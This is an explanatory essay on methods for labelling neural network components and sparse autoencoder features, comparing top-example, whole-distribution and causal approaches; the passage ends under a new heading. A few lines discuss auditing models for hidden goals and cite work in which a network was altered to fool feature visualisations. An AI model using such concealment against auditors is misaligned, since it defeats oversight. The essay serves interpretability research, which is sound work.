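# Naming Model Components: Strongest Activations, Typical Activations and Causal Tests

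## Components, activations and three ways to name them

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Training adjusts the numbers in that series until the outputs are good, but nobody decides beforehand what the intermediate results will stand for. Interpretability researchers try to find out afterwards, often by dividing the network into small components and giving each one a label, a short description such as "Arabic script" or "errors in code".

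Neuronpedia, a public website that collects such labels, gives a component of a Llama language model the one-word label "curves". An explainer model, a language model that writes labels, produced that word from the inputs on which the component is most active. Another explainer model, using a different method, described it as active on text about plotted graphs and included "versus" and "plot" among its example words. Someone who saw only "curves" might think of bends in a road.

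Researchers want labels for components because there are too many to read through one at a time. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) broke down one layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet into as many as 34 million components. Labels let a researcher search the components for a topic, watch a chosen one while the model runs, or alter it and predict roughly what will happen. These uses all depend on the label being right, and a label can be right about more than one thing.

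### Neurons and channels

A layer of a network multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and adds a constant to each result. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) defines each result as the activation of one neuron on a given input. The layer often then applies another function to these results. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

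In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use the word "neuron" only where something like ReLU makes the individual numbers special. Elsewhere, one table of weights could scramble the numbers and the next could unscramble them without changing what the network computes, so there is no reason to expect any single number to mean anything.

Image networks apply the same pattern detector at every position of the picture. *Feature Visualization* (2017) therefore distinguishes a neuron at one position from a channel, which is all the neurons that share a detector. One label can describe the entire channel. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each component has one activation per token.

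### Why one component may respond to several things

Some neurons respond mostly to one kind of thing, but many respond to several, which makes them harder to label. Researchers call such components polysemantic. *Feature Visualization* shows a neuron that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, recount examples from an image classifier in which one neuron responds to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

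The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that runs across many neurons. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and two numbers. Red is (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2), three arrows spread evenly around a circle. Any mixture of colours is a sum of these arrows. If the two numbers are the activations of two neurons, the second neuron's activation rises with green, falls with blue and does not change with red, so no colour word is a correct label for that neuron.

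Packing three colours into two numbers gives some different colours the same representation. For example, a dark red (one third red, no green or blue) and a salmon (full red, two thirds each of green and blue) both land on the point (1/3, 0), so nothing later in the network can distinguish them. The ambiguity disappears if no input mixes all three colours. Superposition is therefore useful when concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs and few occur together.

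Elhage and colleagues observed this tradeoff in small networks trained to store five concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network stored only the two most important. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. Storing the extra concepts caused interference, their term for when the presence of one concept makes others look slightly present too. They say it is unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones.

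A neuron can also become mixed without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a network with a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, each with a different correct next word. If the neuron is on in just one situation, the network gets that one right and guesses among three words in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron is on in two situations, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7. Training favors the mixed neuron because it gives the lower loss.

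Some neurons may appear to mix unrelated concepts because they respond to a single word with several senses. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined neurons that standard scores flag as polysemantic, using inputs that contain such words. In about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated a flagged neuron, the two inputs shared a word form. For example, a neuron active on "cell" in both a biology text and a prison memoir would look like a mixture of biology and prisons, but "the word *cell*" would be a good label for it.

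### Features from sparse autoencoders

If concepts are directions, one can look for the directions and label those instead of the neurons. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a long list. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, who trained a set of them for the Qwen3 language models, write the two steps in a simple form. With ReLU as the cut-off, the encoder is

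$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

and the decoder is

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}.$$

Here $x$ is the list of the model's activations at one place on one token. The encoder turns it into a much longer list, $f(x)$, in which nearly every entry is zero. Each entry is the activation of one feature. The decoder assigns every feature a direction, which is a column of $W_{dec}$, multiplies each direction by its feature's activation, and adds everything up to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$. Training adjusts the $W$ tables and the $b$ constants, penalising both the distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ and the total activity in $f(x)$.

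Templeton and colleagues reconstructed Claude 3 Sonnet's activations using, on average, fewer than 300 active features per token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, so up to 35% may lie outside the features.

Zhang and Wang (2026) explain in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that an SAE's encoder controls when a feature is active, while its decoder determines what the feature writes back into the model. A component can have an input label, which names what activates it, or an output label, which names what it makes the model produce. Bricken and colleagues point out that an SAE learns only from the model's activations, not from their effects on the output, so its training doesn't guarantee that one description will fit both what activates a feature and what the feature makes the model produce.

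SAEs do not eliminate polysemantic components either. Zhang and Wang tested features from more than 600 SAEs by giving a judge model a feature's label and three texts, on which the feature had low, medium and high activation, and asking it to order the texts by activation. The judge got the order exactly right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features that account for the largest share of total activation, and 64.1% of the time for the rest. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time. The gap between the two groups is modest, but one would hope for the most active features to be the clearest. A wrong order can result from a poor label as well as from a polysemantic feature.

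### What an activation distribution looks like

A component's activation distribution is how often each activation value occurs when the model runs over a large dataset. Most of these values are zero. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) found that on an average input, only 3.0% of neurons were above zero after ReLU in the language model T5-Base, and 6.3% in an image model. SAE features are active even less often. In *Features that Make a Difference* (2024), the median feature was active on between 0.24% and 1.10% of tokens, depending on the type of SAE.

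Components are weakly active far more often than they are strongly active. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an image-network unit that responds to curves at a particular angle. The unit was active in 11% of cases, usually very weakly, and the frequency of its activations fell exponentially with their strength. Strong activations were too rare to see on an ordinary plot of the distribution.

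The inputs that activate a feature also change with the strength of the activation. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of their model's training text. Arabic accounted for 25% of the tokens when the feature was barely active and 98% when its activation was above 5. The strongest activations of the best-known feature in Claude 3 Sonnet are nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker ones include other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for this pattern. Weak activation might reflect low confidence or a looser association, it might be interference, the SAE might have separated the concepts badly, or the label might be slightly wrong. These explanations have quite different consequences for choosing a label, and we can't tell from the shape of the distribution alone which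 is correct.

### One component, three labels

Suppose a component in a language model has the following activations over a dataset of one million tokens.

| Number of tokens | Activation | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 999,000 | 0 | everything else |
| 900 | 1 | general travel writing |
| 100 | 20 | names of bridges |

Suppose also that when a researcher amplifies the component, the model writes invitations to visit.

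To label a component by its strongest activations, a researcher collects the top examples, which are the inputs on which its activation is highest. All of them mention bridges, whether the researcher collects ten or a hundred, so the label is "bridges".

A colleague who labels the component by its whole activation distribution samples from all the text that activates it. In a random sample of twenty examples, about eighteen come from general travel writing and two name bridges. The typical activation, near the middle of the nonzero values, is 1. The colleague labels the component "travel writing", perhaps with a note about bridges.

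Labelling by intervention means changing the component and seeing what happens to the output. In this example, the label is "invitations to visit", which neither colleague would have guessed from the bridge names or the travel articles.

All three people are right. "Bridges" describes the inputs that activate the component most strongly, "travel writing" describes nine in ten of the inputs that activate it at all, and "invitations to visit" describes its effect on what the model writes. Real components can be just as hard to name. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) report a feature in Google's Gemma 2 model that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but they had no simple description of the inputs that activate it.

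One measure of an input label is its specificity, which is how often the labelled concept is present when the component is active. Over all 1,000 active tokens, "bridges" has a specificity of 10% and "travel writing" has a specificity of 90%. Over only the tokens with an activation of 20, the specificity of "bridges" rises to 100%, so a specificity figure means little unless the reader knows which activations it includes.

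Sensitivity is how often the component is active when the labelled concept is present. Measuring it requires looking at inactive tokens too, because a list of active examples, however long, leaves out the cases where the concept is present and the component is inactive. For example, in a dataset that names bridges on 125 tokens and contains 9,000 tokens of general travel writing, the label "bridges" could have a sensitivity of 80% and "travel writing" only 10%, because the component stays at zero through most of the travel writing.

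Some real features with convincing labels have low sensitivity. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a feature, then checked whether the feature was active on them. Of 1,347 features that scored well on a standard test of interpretability, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Tian, Tian and Hu give the example of a feature for harmful requests. If its sensitivity is low, a researcher who studies it will learn about only some harmful requests.

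Not all papers use "sensitivity" and "specificity" this way. Paulo and colleagues treat the label as a test for whether the component is active. Their sensitivity is the share of active tokens that the label picks out, which is specificity in the sense above. Their specificity is the share of inactive tokens that the label excludes. By their definitions, "bridges" has a low sensitivity of 10% and near-perfect specificity.

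The label "invitations to visit" describes outputs, so neither number applies to it. Evidence for an output label comes from ablation and steering. Ablation means removing the component's contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero, and measuring what changes. In the invented case, it would remove an activation of 20 at each bridge name and 1 in the travel writing, and do nothing on the other 999,000 tokens. When Bricken and colleagues ablated their Arabic feature on a short passage, the model's predictions got worse for every token in Arabic script and better for a full stop.

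An ablation can also show that an active component makes no difference to the behaviour being studied. When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed plural features from the nouns in phrases such as "the men in the park", a small language model produced singular verbs such as "is". But altering other features that were active on plural nouns left the verb unchanged. "Plural noun" would be a fair input label for these other features, but it would mislead readers about how the model chooses its verbs.

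Steering forces the activation to a chosen value while the model runs, even on text where the component would otherwise be at zero. To steer the invented component, a researcher might hold it at 20, or at 200, throughout a conversation about tax returns and watch the invitations appear. Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest recorded value, and Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Steering measures what a component can do at a given setting, which the model may never reach on its own, while ablation measures what the component contributes when the model runs normally.

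Someone searching a model for a hidden goal, one the model pursues without disclosing it, uses labels to choose the few components to examine closely. They would probably pass over this one under the label "bridges", even if the hidden goal were to attract visitors. The opposite error is just as easy to make. A component labeled "deception" because of the texts that activate it may only respond to other people's lies, and Templeton and colleagues warn against confusing a model's knowledge of lying with lying itself.

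## The case for labelling by the strongest activations

Labels like "bridges", which are based on the inputs that activate a component most, are the oldest kind and are still very common. Researchers first made them for image networks, where they could look at the inputs directly, and later applied the method to language models.

### Images made to maximise a unit

Activation maximisation is a search for the input that activates a component most strongly. For an image network, the result is a picture called a feature visualisation. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) credits Erhan and colleagues with introducing the idea in 2009.

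*Feature Visualization* describes a search that begins with an image of random noise. A computer calculates how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the chosen activation, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Without further constraints, this produces fine-grained static that the network responds to strongly but that no photograph contains. Researchers therefore blur the image during the search, or shift and rotate it slightly before each step so that only robust patterns remain. They can also restrict the search to pictures that an image generator could produce. These look the most realistic, but it is unclear how much of the picture comes from the network under study and how much from the generator.

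A synthetic image can separate what causes the activation from what merely accompanies it in photographs, but it can also mislead. For one unit in *Feature Visualization*, the synthetic image had eyes and downward curves, which suggested the tops of dogs' heads. When the search had to produce several different images, some had no eyes and one curved upwards, so fur texture looked like a better label. Photographs that activated the unit were broadly consistent with that label, and included one of a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur.

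In tests with people, photographs were at least as good a guide as synthetic images to what activates a unit. Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed participants images that strongly activated a unit and asked which of two new photographs would also strongly activate it. Participants were right 92% of the time after seeing photographs and 82% after seeing synthetic images, compared with 50% expected from guessing. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) set a harder task, asking people to predict how covering part of a photograph would change the activation. Participants were right 67% of the time with synthetic images, about as often with photographs, and 60% of the time with no images.

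Geirhos and colleagues then asked whether a network processes a synthetic image in the way it processes a photograph. They used an unaltered Inception-V1, a standard image classifier, and made visualisations for the units in its last layer, each of which stands for a known class such as "cat". At every earlier layer, they compared the activations for each visualisation with those for photographs of the same class, on a scale where two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The visualisations scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network, and the similarity rose only in the last third.

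They also proved that knowing where a function reaches its maximum and minimum, and what those values are, reveals very little about its values elsewhere. For example, two units could have the same highest activation on the same image, while one stays near zero on every other image and the other is high on half of them. Without strong assumptions about the unit, we can't be sure from a visualisation even whether a new image's activation will be closer to the unit's maximum or its minimum.

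Some difference in how a network processes synthetic images and photographs is expected if a synthetic image isolates the cause of an activation, because it should then lack the lawns and sofas common in cat photographs. Geirhos and colleagues accept this for simple properties such as colours and edges, but they point out that the gap extends to middle layers thought to respond to parts of objects, where a good cat picture should look like a cat. The proof concerns what can be guaranteed for every possible unit, and visualisations may be more reliable for the units that training produces than in the worst case. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis, and advise researchers to look at examples from a dataset as well.

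Their experiments with altered networks matter more for an auditor, because a developer with something to hide could alter a network in the same way. They added computations to one layer of another classifier and made all of that layer's 512 units produce nearly the same visualisation, without changing the network's accuracy.

### Top examples in image networks

Top examples avoid the problem of unnatural images, because every one of them comes from a dataset. They also made it possible to automate the labelling. *Network Dissection* (2017) uses Broden, a collection of images in which people have marked the location of colours, textures, objects and scenes pixel by pixel. For each channel, the method finds the activation that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all the images, and counts the channel as "on" above that value. It then compares the "on" region with the region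 of each marked concept by dividing their overlap by their combined area:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|\text{on} \cap \text{concept}|}{|\text{on} \cup \text{concept}|}$$

The highest-scoring concept becomes the channel's label if its score is above 0.04. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that this threshold is surprisingly low and that even the best examples shown reach only 30%. *Network Dissection* had already reported that changing the threshold alters how many channels get a label but not the qualitative results.

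Some of the low scores result from the 0.5% rule. If a concept covers 5% of the positions, a channel that is "on" at 0.5% of them can score at most 10%, even if it is never "on" outside the concept. But a poor label can also score 0.04. If the concept and the "on" region are the same size, the channel passes when the concept is present at only 8% of the positions where the channel is "on". The score alone therefore can't distinguish a precise label for a small part of a concept from a mostly wrong one.

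*Network Dissection* can only choose among the concepts in Broden, while MILAN, the method of *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), writes its own phrases. According to *DeViL* (2023), MILAN learned from more than 50,000 human descriptions, which researchers collected by showing people the 15 images that most activated each unit, with everything masked out except the regions where the unit was active. MILAN's phrases can be narrower than a person's for the same unit. For one unit, a person wrote "noses" and MILAN wrote "dog noses". For another, a person wrote "green animals and plants" and MILAN wrote "grass".

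CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model trained to match images with text, labels a neuron from the 100 images that activate it most strongly. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) reports that 15 images are 0.03% of its test set and 100 are 0.2%.

### Labels written by a language model

In 2023 Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, brought top examples to text and handed the writing to GPT-4. They labelled the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe the procedure:

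1. Run 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and record every neuron's activation on every token.
2. For each neuron, keep the five excerpts that contain its highest activations.
3. Show these excerpts to GPT-4, the explainer model, as a list of tokens with an activation beside each one, and ask for a short description.
4. Give only the description to a simulator, another copy of GPT-4, and have it predict the neuron's activation on each token of new excerpts.
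5. Score the description by the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron's activations, and a score near 0 means that the description barely helps predict them. OpenAI's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons got a description scoring at least 0.8, but that the descriptions of the vast majority scored poorly. Many of these neurons may have no short description, for the reasons that led researchers to use sparse autoencoders.

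According to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), Bills and colleagues also tried random excerpts but found that GPT-4 wrote better descriptions from strongly activating ones. They also had trouble scoring descriptions on random text, because a neuron is active so rarely that a random sample may contain almost nothing to predict. They therefore also reported scores on a mixture of top and random excerpts, and these scores were more encouraging.

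Scoring labels by correlation favours those drawn from strong activations, because correlation gives large values much more weight than small ones. The invented component from the previous section has an activation of 20 on 100 of the dataset's 125 bridge names and 1 on 900 of its 9,000 tokens of general travel writing. A simulator that predicts activity on every bridge name gets a correlation of 0.88. One that predicts activity on all the general travel writing gets 0.05, although that label fits nine in ten of the active tokens. OpenAI accordingly describes a score of 0.8 as a sign that a description accounts for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior".

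Lee and colleagues found that the explainer model doesn't need a long list of activations. They gave it the plain text of each excerpt instead, followed by the tokens on which the neuron was most active. This cut the prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average score on random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. The change made no significant difference with GPT-4. Adding the exact activations back tended to make the descriptions slightly worse.

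### Current practice

Many papers from 2026 still label components by their strongest activations. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) gives GPT-5 the 15 responses with the highest activation for each feature and asks what they share. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) shows a judge model a neuron's top 20 images and asks whether the neuron responds to one thing or to several. The top images may not be enough to decide this, since a neuron with only cats in its top 20 and cars further down would count as responding to one thing.

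Other researchers use top examples to make a first guess, then test it. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026), a model proposes concepts for clusters of a neuron's top images, and an image generator then makes new pictures of each concept to test whether they activate the neuron. *AnyBottle* (2026) starts from only four top images, but lets the labelling model run up to 25 rounds of experiments before it answers.

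Mixing top examples with others is also common. The explainer model in *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) receives five top examples and five random ones, with a note that the random set guards against over-fitting to the extremes. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top examples plus five from each quarter of the nonzero activations. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes sampling from across the distribution as the typical method. Top examples are still widely used, but a reader can't assume that a published label is based on them alone.

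### Why researchers favour strong activations

The simplest reason to label a feature by its strongest activations is that they are easier to understand. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 active passages for each of four features in Claude 3 Sonnet, on a scale from 0 (no connection to the label) to 3 (the label fits cleanly). Passages with strong activations all matched the labels well, and the ratings fell as the activations weakened. They picked these four features for their straightforward labels, so the results are close to a best case.

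Larger samples give similar results. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) studied components that capture what changes in a language model when developers train it to reason at length. They had a model write a description of each component and use it to pick out active passages, a task on which guessing scores 0.50. The scores were 0.82 to 0.84 with top examples and 0.69 to 0.73 with passages sampled evenly from all the active text. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, also found weak activations harder to match to a description, especially when the SAE had fewer features. Oikarinen and Weng cite a 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues in which people, too, could often make sense of the highest activations but quickly found a wider range hard to follow.

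These results can support either side. If the top examples resemble each other, a description of them is easy to write and confirm, but it may cover only a small part of what the component responds to. The lower scores on text that activates the component at typical levels might mean that those activations are noise, or that the descriptions are too narrow.

Labelling by the strongest activations also takes little compute, because the explainer model has to read only a few examples per feature. *Circuit Insights* (2025), which takes Neuronpedia's descriptions as a baseline and traces them to the method of Bills and colleagues, notes that earlier work found little benefit beyond five to ten top examples. Reading so few examples saves a lot of compute across millions of features. Collecting them saves none, since finding the top examples requires running the model over the whole dataset, and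 a random selection of active examples could be gathered from the same run with no more compute.

Templeton and colleagues give a more ambitious reason, which is that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour. Bricken and colleagues had already argued this for a single-layer model, where a feature adds to the score of each possible next word in proportion to its activation, apart from a rescaling step. They weighted each activation of their Arabic feature by its size and found that most of the total came from Arabic text. With the same weighting, bridges account for 2,000 of the invented component's 2,900 units of activation (69%), although they make up only a tenth of its active tokens.

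They say that for models with many layers, the case rests on conjecture and lacks a "watertight argument". Later layers could fail to respond to an activation until it passes some level, or stop responding to further increases. Even if a single strong activation has a larger effect than a single weak one, weak activations may have a larger effect in total because they are much more common. If the invented component had an activation of 1 on 9,000 tokens of travel writing instead of 900, travel writing would supply 82% of the total. Oikarinen and Weng measured this in an image network and found that most of the effect came from outside the very top inputs, and a later section examines their measurements.

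### What weak activations might be

Templeton and colleagues do not expect very weak activations to mean much. They found that setting the weakest ones to zero can make a feature more specific without making the SAE's reconstruction of the model's activations much worse. But they also found that weak activations are often still somewhat related to the label. For example, their feature for transit infrastructure is weakly active on mechanical instructions about which holes to pass parts through.

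Their possible explanations for vague weak activations would each mean something different for a label from top examples.

| Possible explanation | Consequence for a label from top examples |
|---|---|
| The strength of the activation represents how confident the model is that the concept is present | The label is right, and weak activations are guesses, some of them wrong |
| Central examples activate the feature strongly and related ideas weakly | The label is too narrow |
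| The SAE has not separated the concepts cleanly | The label may be right for a concept in the model, but the feature is a blurred copy of it |
| Other features interfere | The label is right, and weak activations are mostly noise |
| The label slightly misdescribes what the feature does | The label is wrong, and weak activations show where |

Interference is the explanation that best supports labelling by the strongest activations. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) describes how it arises. Two features don't interfere if their directions are at right angles, but if the directions partly overlap, activity in one can register as activity in the other. If the overlap is 0.3, an unrelated feature with an activation of 10 adds 3 to the component's reading.

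A short calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose that a concept is present on 0.1% of inputs, with a strength that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The component's reading is that strength, or zero if the concept is absent, plus noise from other features. The noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the concept is present at a reading of $r$ is

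$$P(\text{present} \mid r) = \frac{0.001\, g(r)}{0.001\, g(r) + 0.999\, \varphi(r)}$$

where $\varphi(r)$ is the density of the noise at $r$ and $g(r)$ is the density of readings when the concept is present. For readings from 3 to 5, $g(r)$ is almost exactly 0.1.

In a million inputs, 1,000 contain the concept, and their readings are spread over about ten units, or roughly 100 inputs per unit. The readings of the other 999,000 cluster around zero and thin out extremely fast away from it.

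| Reading | Inputs with the concept, per unit of reading | Inputs without it, per unit of reading | Chance that the concept is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 4,427 | 2.2% |
| 4 | 100 | 134 | 42.8% |
| 5 | 100 | 1.5 | 98.5% |

The concept is almost certainly present at a reading of 5 but almost certainly absent at a reading of 3, even though readings as high as 3 are rare. A researcher who sampled readings around 3 would see unrelated text and might conclude that the component has no clear meaning, when it actually tracks a single concept. The Arabic feature described by Bricken and colleagues has a similar profile.

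The calculation supports using a cut-off more than it supports reading only the top few examples. Half of the inputs that contain the concept have readings below 5, so someone who looks only above that value will nearly always be right about what they see but will miss half of the cases. Someone who looks only at the top twenty examples would miss far more. The right cut-off also depends on how common the concept is. If the concept were present on 1% of inputs, the chance that an input contained it would be 19% at a reading of 3 and already 88% at a reading of 4. The calculation also assumes random noise, whereas interference in a real model comes from particular features. If a bridge feature overlaps with a tunnel feature, many of its weak activations will be on tunnels, and they will look just like a looser association.

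A stronger objection is that the later layers of the model receive the weak readings too. A researcher can ignore a reading of 3, but a later layer that multiplies it by a weight and adds it to a sum is affected by it whether or not the concept is present. In the example, if later layers receive every positive reading, about 99% of the total activation they receive comes from inputs without the concept. If they receive only readings above 4, about 97% comes from inputs with it. A label from top examples would therefore describe nearly all of what the component passes on in the second case, but almost none of it in the first. Rounding weak activations to zero partially tests which case applies, but Templeton and colleagues judged the effect of rounding by how well the SAE still reconstructed the model's activations, and a small reconstruction error could change what the model writes.

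## The case for labelling by the whole activation distribution

Some researchers want a label to fit a component's whole activation distribution, because weak activations also reach the model's later layers. A label based only on the top examples can fail to do this. For example, the name of the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet fits only a small part of the text that activates it.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

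Templeton and colleagues named the feature after its top examples. It was one of the four features for which Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 active passages each, using this scale:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The name has nothing to do with the passage |
| 1 | The name is only vaguely related to the passage, or relates to a part of it far from the active token |
| 2 | The name is loosely related to the active token, or relates to the text near it |
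| 3 | The name cleanly describes the text that activates the feature |

Templeton and colleagues found the high ratings of the strongest activations encouraging.

In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, the blogger Robert_AIZI drew a different conclusion from their graph of the ratings. Robert_AIZI estimates by eye that fewer than 10% of the feature's activations are strong enough to fit the name, and that the true share could be as low as 1%. The median activation gets a rating of 0, so the bridge is irrelevant to a typical passage that activates the feature. Robert_AIZI compares the name to calling water "the drowning liquid", which fits extreme cases but would give someone very little understanding of water.

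How much this matters depends on how the label is used. The name works well enough for someone who wants to force the feature to a very high value to make the model talk about the bridge, but badly for someone who wants to use a feature as an alarm. Robert_AIZI's example is a feature that Templeton and colleagues labelled as responding to errors in code. An operator who shut the model down whenever this feature was active would get too many false alarms, because its weak activations often occur on text without errors. Requiring a stronger activation would prevent many of the false alarms but miss some real errors.

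None of this shows that the feature fails to activate on mentions of the bridge. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity hard to measure, but they ran a basic check using the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge, in several languages. The feature was strongly active in every language and had the highest average activation of any feature. Robert_AIZI suggests a fuller test, which is to search a large body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plot the activation on every occurrence. Another suggestion, which would take little work, is for Anthropic's website to add a figure to the examples it shows from several levels of activation, giving each group's share of all the activations.

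### Counting activations or weighting them

A defender of the name can reply that strong activations should count for more than weak ones. One can write the share of a component's activity that belongs to bridges as

$$\text{share}_p = \frac{\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{bridges}} a_t^{\,p}}{\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{active}} a_t^{\,p}}$$

where $a_t$ is the activation on token $t$, and $p$ sets how much extra weight the strong activations get. The invented component from the first section has an activation of 20 on 100 bridge names and 1 on 900 tokens of travel writing.

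| Weight of each active token | Bridges | Travel writing | Share for bridges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ($p = 0$) | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Its activation ($p = 1$) | 2,000 | 900 | 69% |
| Its activation squared ($p = 2$) | 40,000 | 900 | 98% |

Bridges make up a small minority, about two-thirds, or nearly all of what the component responds to, depending on what we assume an activation does.

Weighting all activations above zero equally assumes that they all matter equally. That is true for an alarm that goes off whenever the component is active, and it would be true for a later layer that responded fully to the slightest activation.

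Weighting by strength assumes that a component's effect grows in proportion to its activation. An SAE feature's contribution to the reconstruction does grow in exact proportion, but its effect on the text the model then generates may not.

Squared weights suit questions about reconstruction error. SAE training measures error as a squared distance, so deleting a feature from an otherwise perfect reconstruction adds an error proportional to the square of its activation. Deleting weak activations therefore adds little error, which helps explain why Templeton and colleagues could round them to zero without making the reconstruction much worse.

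By the same arithmetic, a defender of the Golden Gate Bridge label would have to show that the feature's activations on the bridge are much stronger than the rest. If they make up 10% of all its activations, they must be nine times as strong, on average, to supply half of the total. If they make up 1%, they must be ninety-nine times as strong. With squared weights, and equal activations within each group, they need to be only three or about ten times as strong.

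Even a correct weighting wouldn't show how the model uses the weak activations. Suppose that a later component adds the bridge feature's activation to that of a feature for positive sentiment, and responds when the sum passes a threshold. A researcher who knows the bridge feature's name can explain the result when the feature is strongly active. But a weak activation on a cheerful passage about something else may also push the sum past the threshold, and the name wouldn't explain that result because it doesn't fit the passage.

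### Sampling examples from the whole distribution

The simplest way to label a component by its whole activation distribution is to keep the explainer model and change the examples it reads. A researcher can pick active examples at random, or sort them by activation into ten groups of equal size (deciles) and take the same number from each. They can also divide the range of activation values into bands of equal width and take the same number from every band that contains examples.

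For the invented component, sampling twenty examples by decile gives exactly two bridge names and eighteen pieces of travel writing. Random sampling gives the same mixture on average, but has a 12% chance of including no bridge names. Bands of equal width give ten of each, because all the activations fall in the lowest or highest band. Robert_AIZI criticises Anthropic's website for using evenly spaced bands, which make strong activations look much more common than they are.

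Sampling widely can also miss what a component responds to most strongly. Suppose that a component's strongest 1% of activations are on a topic that appears nowhere else. Forty random examples would miss the topic 67% of the time. Taking four examples from each decile barely helps. The topic makes up only a tenth of the top decile, so all four examples from that decile would miss it 66% of the time. A researcher who looked at the top examples would find it immediately.

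Paulo and colleagues compared top, random and decile sampling on more than 500 SAE features. Their explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B, normally read forty examples of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked. They tested the resulting labels in two main ways:

- In detection, a scorer model reads the label and a set of texts, and picks out the texts that activate the feature.
- In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the scorer model decides whether the marks are on the tokens that the label describes.

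The two tests catch different mistakes. If a feature is active on the word "stop" only in legal documents, the label "the word *stop*" could score well on fuzzing, because it identifies the right token, but worse on detection, because it also fits many texts where the feature is inactive. Both tests are much cheaper than simulation, the older test in which a model predicts the activation on every token. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B costs about $600 to $700 by detection or fuzzing and at least $3,600 by simulation. The saving let them test each label on 100 active texts, ten from each decile, and 100 inactive ones.

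Labels from top examples scored lower on average in both tests than labels from random or decile sampling, which scored about the same as each other. Labels from top examples produced fewer false positives but more false negatives. All three kinds of label scored worse on weakly active texts, and the drop was steepest for labels from top examples.

Paulo and colleagues call this weakness low sensitivity. In the terms of the first section, it is low specificity over the whole distribution.

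Labels from decile sampling have the opposite weakness, as some are too broad to be useful. One label in the paper begins "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas", which would fit almost any sentence. An explainer model that has to cover bridge names and travel writing in one phrase may produce "places", which is accurate for both but less informative than a label for either one.

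### How the test examples affect the score

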